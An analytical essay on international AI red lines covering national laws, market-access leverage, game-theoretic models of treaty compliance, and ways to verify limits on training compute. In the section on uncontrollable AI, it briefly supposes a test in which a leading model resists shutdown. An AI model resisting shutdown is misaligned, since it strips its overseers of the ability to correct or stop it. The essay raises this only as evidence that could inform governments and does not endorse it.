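No prohibition in the study states the capability level at which it takes effect. Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice largely could not provide the basis for an agreement on red lines. This seriously weakens the hope that a ban on the most dangerous capabilities will emerge from national laws without negotiation. It is less of a problem for bans on manipulation, the exploitation of children and intrusive surveillance, because many countries already had laws they could adapt.

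The study records what official texts require, but practice may be better or worse. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency only recommended openness about AI, and industry resisted at first. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to another expert. Chile thus achieved roughly what a red line on impersonation is meant to achieve, without a prohibition. However, these are individual experts' accounts, and the companies were giving up very little.

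Eleven of the jurisdictions also have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could close such gaps on their own, before agreeing on any list of red lines. In a similar move, Dubai's financial centre, which has its own data-protection law, wrote two conditional prohibitions in 2023 and added outside certification in 2026 to check compliance with them.

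### American state laws

The American states regulate some of the developers that these twenty jurisdictions cannot reach, but they prohibit very little. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

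A developer that publishes, reports and submits to audit as required can still build or release a dangerous model. The penalties are also much smaller than Europe's. The RAISE Act covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a fine at Europe's 7 percent rate would be more than $35 million.

But the state laws could supply some of what the prohibitions lack. Most of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach. A reporting duty requires the developer to disclose what went wrong, and an audit adds an outside check. Regulators in Brussels or Seoul can also read a safety framework published in California. The evidence would still be incomplete. In a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules, cited by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for combining related incidents that are individually too small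 to report.

A developer's home state could prohibit a model before it is built, which foreign governments can hardly do. But no government in the patchwork of national laws and coalitions both hosts leading developers and is willing to forbid them anything.

### How market access carries a rule abroad

Governments that host no leading AI developer rely mainly on their power over what companies may sell. Suppose the EU requires every AI system sold there to refuse a certain request. A company will probably comply if its European revenue is large enough to justify the cost. If making a separate European version would cost more than applying the rule everywhere, customers in Brazil and Kenya get the European version too. Their governments can then adopt the same rule with little opposition, because companies already follow it. Scholars call this the Brussels effect.

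The GDPR spread this way. Companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Christoph (2026), a contributor to the debate that Schwab and colleagues review, doubts that AI rules will travel as well, because training the model is the expensive part, and a company can use the same model everywhere while supplying fuller documentation in Europe. Iradukunda (2025), by contrast, argues that companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose models will tend to follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising models for each market would be costly.

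Both may be right about different rules, as the new ban on intimate images shows. The European Union suggests safeguards that include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which would change the model for users everywhere. It also suggests output filters, which a company could switch on in Europe and leave off elsewhere. A company that wanted to keep offering the feature abroad would choose the filter. The ban on social scoring has even less effect outside Europe, since a supplier can stop selling to European customers.

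Market access is therefore most likely to spread rules that change the model itself. Capability-based red lines are rules of this kind, but governments have made few of them binding, which is a problem for the coalition view. If the EU made one binding, its effects might reach far beyond Europe.

A coalition can also use its governments' buying power. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI makes suppliers test their systems before release and again after a major update. If several big economies demanded evidence of the same tests, developers would have a reason to produce it wherever they were based. Members could also restrict trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer, or make market access depend on an audit, as the Beijing scientists proposed.

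### Where market access fails

A government cannot threaten to exclude a foreign army from its market. The EU's AI Act leaves out military systems, and many national laws have similar exclusions. In military AI, market power can also work against a red line, when a large customer uses its purchasing power to weaken a company's own limits. In early 2026 the US government required Anthropic to allow every lawful defence use of its models. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which no law obliged it to keep. The government then cut ties with the company and designated it a national security risk, according to Global Partners Digital.

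State surveillance is similarly hard to prevent. A government that wants to score or track its citizens can build the system itself or buy it from a supplier that does no business in Europe. Article 5 also governs sales and use within the EU, so it does not by itself stop a European firm from selling a scoring system to a foreign ministry. The citizens most at risk may live under governments that no coalition of importers can influence.

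A regulator that orders the recall of a model with downloadable weights cannot retrieve the copies, and the developer may have no European customers to lose. The EU's new ban takes account of this, because its test for safeguards depends partly on how the company released the system and on whether someone could produce the images without significant technical modification. A developer whose model needs substantial retraining to produce them may therefore have complied. Anyone who retrains the model and makes the images would still violate the ban, but investigators would have to find that person first.

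Finally, a company can leave a jurisdiction. A fine based on worldwide turnover is a much greater threat to a firm with offices and customers in Europe than to one with neither, and the AI Office's inspectors can enter only premises in the EU. Countries with smaller markets have even less influence, because a developer would lose little by withdrawing from Peru or Kenya.

A larger coalition has more leverage over a company, since leaving twenty markets costs far more than leaving one, but only if its members demand the same thing. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A model between those figures faces the EU's strictest duties but falls below South Korea's threshold. Governments that want to use their combined markets to enforce a red line would first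 have to negotiate a common definition. That is much of the work of writing a treaty, although they could do it without the countries most likely to refuse.

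## Whether states would gain more by complying or by cheating

Whatever form an agreement on a red line takes, each government will later have to decide whether to comply when it could gain by crossing the line. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when complying is the better choice. It shows which conditions matter most and why people who want the same ban disagree about whether it would hold, but it cannot predict what a particular government will do.

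### A two-state example

Suppose two states agree to respect a red line. Each then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or cross it. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for the state making the choice.

| | The other state holds back | The other state crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Cross | 4 | 1 |

If one state holds back, the other gets 4 by crossing the red line and 3 by holding back. If one state crosses, the other gets 1 by crossing and 0 by holding back. Each state does better by crossing whatever the other does, so both cross and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collective action problem. Promising beforehand to hold back does not help, because a state that has promised still gains by crossing.

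The prospects are much better if the two states face this choice again and again. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low for a government that is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose each state holds back until the other crosses, and from then on always crosses. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks it gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

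3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

This condition is easy to meet. An interest rate of 5 percent per round corresponds to a δ of about 0.95. Two states with ordinary patience could therefore keep to a red line without any authority above them, because each expects the other to retaliate against cheating.

The other state retaliates later if it takes k rounds to find out that a red line has been crossed. The violator gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards, so the condition for compliance becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. If k is 4, δ has to be at least 0.76.

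The payoff from crossing alone matters even more. If it is 31 instead of 4, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 1/3 to (31 − 3)/(31 − 1), or about 0.93. With a delay of four rounds, δ then has to exceed 0.98.

| Payoff from crossing alone | Lowest δ if the other state responds after one round | Lowest δ if it responds after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 31 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

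A government with a δ of 0.95 would respect the red line in three of these four cases. It would cross only if the prize were the larger one and the other state took two rounds to respond. Quick detection is therefore most valuable for the red lines that are most tempting to cross.

These calculations assume the state that held back can still retaliate. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm its rivals, they could not punish it in later rounds, and even a very patient government would face the same incentives as in a single-round game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes one writer's statement of this view, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," and rejects it.

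### Which game the superintelligence race is

Now suppose that crossing alone yields a payoff of only 2, because the forbidden system endangers its builder as well as everyone else, and that the other payoffs stay the same. If the other state holds back, holding back is now better, since it yields 3 rather than 2. If the other state crosses, crossing is still better. Each state's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If the chance that the other holds back is p, holding back yields 3p on average and crossing yields 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 50 percent.

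Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both states hold back and one in which both cross the red line. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual crossing is stable. So governments in a prisoner's dilemma need a credible threat of punishment, but in a trust dilemma they mainly need good evidence that the other side is holding back too.

Much of the dispute over a ban on superintelligence is about which of these games governments are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous to those who take part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race, partly because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,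 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that this plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead that way. Other researchers have built models that allow for both games. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding the risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

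Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate where one game turns into the other. In their model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. Winning after a pause carries no such risk, but pausing makes a state less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. The harm from a catastrophe, C, can be any number.

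Suppose the two states are equally capable and fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The model's formulas then give three results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A C of 1.6 means that a government considers catastrophe worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between victory and defeat. That is not very high, and anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably choose a much larger number. But some officials may see defeat by a rival as almost as bad as catastrophe, as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied. On these formulas, a government that considered the two equally bad would pause only if racing carried a risk of about 50 percent.

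The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a 5 percent risk from racing, a mutual pause is stable only if C is at least about 2.9. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both pause, the laggard has little to gain from pausing and will do so only if C is at least 3.7. A large American lead might therefore make Chinese restraint less likely. A pause is also more attractive in the model than a permanent red line would be, because a state that pauses can still build superintelligence safely later and win, while a state that gave it up permanently could not.

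Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024: open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order, the first AI safety summit and the creation of national safety institutes. It shows growing public and official concern in those years, but the current American administration has since dismissed talk of existential risk. Governments' actions are probably better evidence of which game they think they are in. Rendall and colleagues share Transformer's doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, and point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. A government convinced that the winner would take everything would hardly have allowed its main rival to buy advanced chips.

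Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes cooperation harder. In laboratory experiments on climate cooperation, players contribute money to keep the group from crossing a threshold beyond which everyone suffers heavy losses. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups can coordinate well when they know where the threshold is, but coordination collapses when they do not. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a player who is unsure where the threshold lies is back in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people can no longer control it, so each government may think that a slightly more capable system would still be safe.

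A treaty could set a precise limit well below the likely danger, as MIRI's draft does with training compute. But every government would know that exceeding such a limit slightly would probably do no harm, so some of the temptation to cheat would return. The players in these experiments risked far less than governments would, so the results are only suggestive, but they do count against the hope that fear of catastrophe alone will keep states from crossing a red line.

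### Four red lines with different incentives

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons should be among the easiest for states to keep. An automated launch system gives its owner little advantage in peacetime, and a malfunction could destroy the owner too. Most nuclear powers would probably keep a human in charge whatever their rivals did. The exception is a state that fears a first strike could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as "dead hand", for that situation. Rendall and colleagues think automation might also appeal to weaker states whose position is worsening. An agreement to reduce the risk of a first strike could do more than punishment to keep states compliant with the ban.

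Autonomous weapons are much closer to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. An army that has them may win battles against one that does not, and every army would be safer if none did. A state whose enemy deploys such weapons can also retaliate by deploying its own, but it may do so too late. If a software update is enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, an army could cross the red line shortly before a war and gain most of the benefit before anyone responded. The problem is worse because many countries can make such drones.

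Mass surveillance at home is different because it does no direct harm to other states. Suppose a government gets a payoff of 4 from watching all its citizens and 3 from refraining, whatever other governments do. If the others retaliated by watching their own citizens, the first government would lose nothing, so reciprocity cannot enforce a red line here, however patient the governments are. Other countries could threaten to restrict trade, but the threat is not very credible because they would share the economic losses and gain little.

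Pressure to comply has to come mostly from inside the country. *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on a political science blog, argues that international institutions can change the outcome only when domestic supporters of compliance are strong enough to win with outside help but too weak to win without it. A democracy with independent courts and a divided parliament might meet this condition. A treaty on surveillance would probably work best in the countries that need it least, because a state that already watches its critics closely is unlikely to meet the condition.

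Uncontrollable AI is the hardest of the four to classify. Every government has a reason to prevent it, including the one whose laboratory might build it, so it resembles a trust dilemma. But developers will build systems that they expect to control and that promise enormous gains, and a government that trusts its engineers will expect a payoff closer to 31 than to 2. Evidence that the engineers are wrong, such as a test in which a leading model resists shutdown, could therefore do more to uphold this red line than a larger penalty would. The evidence would have to convince both governments, since one that still expected to win safely would keep racing.

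### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

A global red line involves nearly two hundred states, and no outside authority can make them comply. Without one, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member does better by complying than by leaving or cheating, given how the others will react. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the usual mechanism, in which members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves. This rewards joining and punishes leaving, but members also hurt themselves when they cut back. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can achieve little more than no agreement at all.

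Whether this applies to AI depends on how many states can cross the line. Very few can train the most advanced models at present, which is an advantage over climate policy. The number will rise as computing becomes cheaper, and each additional state makes trust harder to sustain. Suppose a government in the trust dilemma thinks each of the other capable states is 90 percent likely to hold back, and that a single violation would ruin the agreement. With one other state, the chance that all the others hold back is 90 percent. With seven, if their decisions are independent, it falls to 48 percent, and crossing becomes the better choice. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that the least cautious builder may determine the outcome for everybody. A 2020 survey they cite counted 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence, although most of these were probably far from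 the leading edge.

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must attract participants, make them comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Treaties often achieve one or two of these at the expense of the rest. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and all of them complied, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some cuts, but the United States stayed out, and Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above its target.

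In Barrett's account, the World Trade Organization (WTO) is better at enforcement. When the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002 and lost the resulting case, WTO rules allowed the European Union to respond with tariffs of its own. The EU chose politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat was credible because the EU had its own reasons to carry it out, and the United States would have lost far more by leaving the organisation than it gained from the steel tariffs.

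An AI treaty could copy this by denying chips to outsiders, as MIRI's draft would. The threat would be weakest against the United States and China, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring it overwhelming power might accept losing a lot of trade. Barrett also warns that very strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends dividing a large problem into separate agreements, each enforced in the way that suits it. This is a good argument against putting all of the Global Call's red lines in one treaty, because the threat that keeps a company from selling an impersonation service will not stop an army from using autonomous drones.

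### Whether states comply because they have to

Some scholars of international law think these models exaggerate the importance of punishment. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They consider this assumption plausible and more useful than the alternative for improving compliance, but they do not claim to have proved it. They argue that no statistic could settle the matter, because it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

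One reason Chayes and Chayes give for expecting states to comply is that governments have limited time and staff, and do not keep recalculating whether each treaty still serves their interests. Officials follow the rule because it is the rule, and anyone who proposes breaking it openly has to persuade the rest. Another reason is that states choose which treaties to sign. Negotiators spend years reconciling the interests of ministries, armed forces and legislatures, so the final text usually reflects what the government wants, and the process can change what it wants. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is often an ambiguous text, a lack of capacity to carry out promises, or something else short of a deliberate decision to cheat. They would respond with help, discussion and greater openness rather than sanctions, because sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and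 of doubtful effect.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute the explanation. They argue that states prefer treaties that ask little of them, much as a school orchestra whose rehearsals have been cut can still make few mistakes by switching to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

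In their model of a tariff agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cuts get deeper. With a δ of 0.95, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut above about 37 percent. In the two-state example, a larger gain from cheating also requires a longer punishment. With the same δ and a response after one round, one round of mutual crossing deters a state that could gain 4 by crossing alone, but if the state could gain 31, the punishment would have to last 27 rounds.

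Arms control gives this argument some support. Downs and colleagues note that the SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed total nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both superpowers had planned. START cut warheads by about 40 percent without strong enforcement, but the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is unclear how much the treaty changed. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers signed after the First World War, was more ambitious, and several of them broke it. The United States failed to notice most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did not respond effectively to those it knew about. In trade, governments strengthened the WTO's powers of retaliation as they agreed on deeper cuts.

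This evidence is also limited, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and Downs and colleagues call their own measure of depth crude. But their argument is the stronger one for the most demanding red lines. A halt to large training runs would be an extremely deep commitment, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the work it would forbid. The high rate of compliance with existing treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a halt.

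Chayes and Chayes are more convincing about shallow or vague lines. Most nuclear powers would presumably keep humans in charge of launches anyway. Armies could break a rule on "meaningful human control" because they interpreted it differently, and sanctions against an honest misreading would do more harm than good. However, Chayes and Chayes hold that a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance. That standard is sensible for pollution but poor for uncontrollable AI, where even one violation could be too many.

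### Companies, elections and mistakes

The two-state example treats each government as one person with a settled plan. A real government has to control its companies, whose incentives differ from the country's. A developer that cheats may gain an enormous market, while foreign retaliation mostly hurts others. Its government may be unable to prove that it didn't know about the cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has suggested joining the race because it would happen anyway. A player in a trust dilemma reasons the same way when it expects the others to cross the red line.

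Politicians also have shorter time horizons than states. If a round lasts a year and rivals need four rounds to discover a violation, an American president who cheats right after taking office may be gone before the punishment starts. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that election cycles can reward decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. But an opposition party, or a ministry that negotiated the agreement, may expose a violation that the leadership wanted to hide. A government will find it harder to cheat for four rounds if the country has a free press.

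The example also leaves out errors. Both states abandon the agreement for good after one violation, so if there were a 5 percent chance in each round that one side wrongly accused the other, cooperation would last only about twenty rounds on average, even if nobody cheated. A more forgiving rule, with a limited punishment followed by a return to the agreement, would survive mistakes better but deter cheating less. This matters for AI because an inspector may easily mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one.

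### Inspections that reveal too much

States could avoid many of these problems by letting others monitor them closely, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state might arm itself and another monitors it. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that it deters it, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal.

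They conclude that when monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In the two-state example, if the other side responds in the same round, k is 0 and δ⁰ is 1, so the condition holds even when the prize is 31, because the cheater never gets a round in which it crosses alone. Fear of secret cheating therefore does not fully explain why states reject arms control, since they could remove that fear by admitting inspectors. On this account, states refuse inspectors because they would also see other secrets.

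Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could monitor without inspectors. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

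The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases show that the problem is common and that officials took it seriously, but they don't show how many agreements would have succeeded without it. An analysis in War on the Rocks is more optimistic about arms control in tense periods, but it also stresses the need to balance transparency against secrecy.

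According to Coe and Vaynman, the problem is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. A ban on producing nuclear material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into bombs, because production needs large plants that work slowly, while a state can assemble a weapon in a small workshop on a military base. Similarly, a very large AI training run occupies a big data centre for weeks, but a small team can alter a finished model to remove its safeguards. This favours red lines on development over red lines on particular capabilities.

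Even so, AI looks like a difficult case. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. The same chips can train a forbidden model or a translation service, and an inspector who examined the code to see which was being trained might learn how to build a rival system. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty, and Chatham House thinks China would not accept outside access to model weights. Private ownership may help a little, since civilian sites usually hold fewer military secrets, but that advantage will shrink as armed forces come to depend on the same models.

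A stricter red line makes the problem worse because it requires more monitoring. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters much less to a state that already faces a hundred. A total ban on a dangerous kind of AI is a limit of zero, so inspectors would need to see more to enforce it than to enforce a generous cap.

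## Whether violations can be detected

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the kind of red line. Red lines on development are probably the easiest to check at present because a large training run is hard to hide, although this advantage is shrinking as training gets cheaper.

### The traces of a large training run

Based on figures in MIRI's draft treaty, a developer would need nearly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips to perform 10²⁴ calculations in a month. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would occupy about 13,000 chips for three months. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so those chips alone could draw 9 megawatts, about as much as 7,000 American homes. They also need cooling, a strong grid connection, fast links between them, and engineers who know what the machines are doing. Many people have to sell, deliver, power and run the equipment,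 and any of them may keep records or tell others about it.

Chips are the most useful trace because so few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be difficult to find. Counting chips also reveals more than counting data centres, because several data centres can increasingly work together on one training run. Governments would locate the chips through declarations and inspections, then monitor them. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes looking for them using mandatory reporting, sales records, intelligence and data on power consumption.

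A low limit is harder to police than a high one. Thirteen thousand chips need a large building with its own power supply, but four hundred fit in one big room, and many companies and universities have legitimate reasons to own that many.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how governments could check each other's AI development. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and it considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It gives inspectors two tasks: confirming that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is and follows the rules, and confirming that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres.

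Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, which they call layers, for verifying compliance. Each could be sufficient by itself if fully developed, and using several together would compensate for the weaknesses of each.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Needs research, and some chips may need replacing |
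| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, but some versions could fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready |
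| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Already in use |

Governments could use the layers of verification that rely on people sooner than the others, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect both whistleblowing and interviews to be effective. Their effectiveness probably depends heavily on the country. An engineer in California who reports a secret project risks losing their career and being sued, while one in an authoritarian state may risk prison. American negotiators would therefore notice that an agreement relying mainly on whistleblowers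 would reveal more about the United States than about China.

Chips, network taps and sensors don't depend on people having the courage to report violations, but they need much more work. Engineers have to design chips whose security both sides can examine, then persuade manufacturers to adopt the designs. Network taps require a reliable way to tell from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. Sensors require tamper-proof enclosures and good estimates of how much power a given job should use. Both taps and sensors also require small computing clusters that rival governments trust, so that inspectors can analyse a developer's data without taking it away. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they warn that a determined state could probably get round all three kinds of hardware until this research makes substantial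 progress.

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the mechanisms they studied are years from use. One of the more promising is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can record the chip's activity. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test a version in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. Another promising mechanism is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside connection that is fast enough to send out a chatbot's answers and too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

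Whatever the equipment, the owner of a data centre would record what its chips did, and inspectors would confirm as much of the record as they could. The owner would then have to show that the unconfirmed chip time was too short for a forbidden run. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the limit is 10²⁴ calculations, a forbidden run takes about 280,000 chip-hours by the draft treaty's figures. Confirming 95 percent of the record leaves 360,000 chip-hours unconfirmed, which is enough for such a run. Confirming 99 percent leaves 72,000, which is too little in one month but just enough over four. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to verify, because a run of that size takes 28 million chip-hours, more than the whole data centre can provide in a month.

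Governments could start without any of this technology if they allowed physical inspections. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technical methods, so governments could verify many agreements very soon if they needed to. The obstacle is political, since states fear what else inspectors would learn.

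Verification can also do harm. Baker and colleagues warn that careless monitoring could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They would limit monitoring to very large projects. If a device can both monitor a chip and switch it off, they would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also warn that better lie-detection technology, which might make interviews more reliable, could be abused.

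### What inspections would and would not find

Suppose a country declares 100 data centres and one of them is running a forbidden training job. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 20 percent chance of picking the violator. If the violation continues and they draw a new random sample of 20 in each of five rounds, they have about a 67 percent chance of picking it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). They could reach all 100 sites in five rounds by never repeating a visit, but drawing a new sample keeps every operator at risk of a visit in every round.

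These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise one only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to 10 percent per round and 41 percent over five rounds.

Whether a 20 percent chance is enough depends on how tempting the violation is. In the two-state example from the previous section, each state gets 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if both cross the red line. Let T be the payoff from crossing alone and q the chance in each round that the other state finds out, after which both cross for good. For a government with a δ of 0.95, keeping the agreement is worth 60 in total, and cheating is worth

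(T + 19q)/(0.05 + 0.95q).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

q ≥ (T − 3)/38.

If T is 4, q has to be about 3 percent, so inspectors could deter cheating by visiting three of the 100 sites in each round. If T is 31, q has to be about 74 percent, so they would have to visit 74. A few random inspections can therefore discourage modest violations. But if a state expected superintelligence to give it overwhelming power, inspectors would need to watch nearly everything all the time, which is why so much research concerns permanent monitoring devices.

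Inspectors have no chance of visiting a 101st data centre that the country never declared, however many rounds they carry out, because it is not on their list. Governments can find such a site only through other means, such as missing chips, a whistleblower or intelligence, and then demand to see it. If three independent sources each had a 30 percent chance of noticing it within a year, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one did. In practice the sources would probably not be independent, because a government that can keep its engineers silent is also hard to spy on.

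### How a fixed limit weakens over time

Governments mostly worry about what a model can do, not how much computing went into it, and the computing needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better algorithms and data. If it falls threefold each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, an ability that nearly 400 H100s can train in a month today would need about 130 next year and 14 in three years. The draft would make owners declare clusters of more than 16 H100s, so a cluster of 14 would not have to be declared.

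The decline may now be faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This appears to be the cost of running models rather than training them, so for training the figure is better treated as a pessimistic scenario than a measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) concludes that progress is speeding up, based on figures OpenAI published in November. The post also quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks more efficient use of computing explains a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

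Each entry in the table is the size of run a developer would need today to match what a fixed limit of 10²⁴ calculations will allow later.

| Years after the limit takes effect | If the computing needed falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

Under the slower estimate, a computing limit that looks strict today would in three years permit a model comparable to one that now takes 27 times as much computing as the limit allows. Under the faster estimate, the limit would by then restrict very little.

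Governments could keep lowering the limit, but to keep pace with a threefold annual decline they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² within three years, and each cut would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection. MIRI's draft allows for such cuts and relies on its research ban to slow the decline. An easily checked limit would then depend on a ban that is very hard to check, because research leaves far fewer traces than a data centre does.

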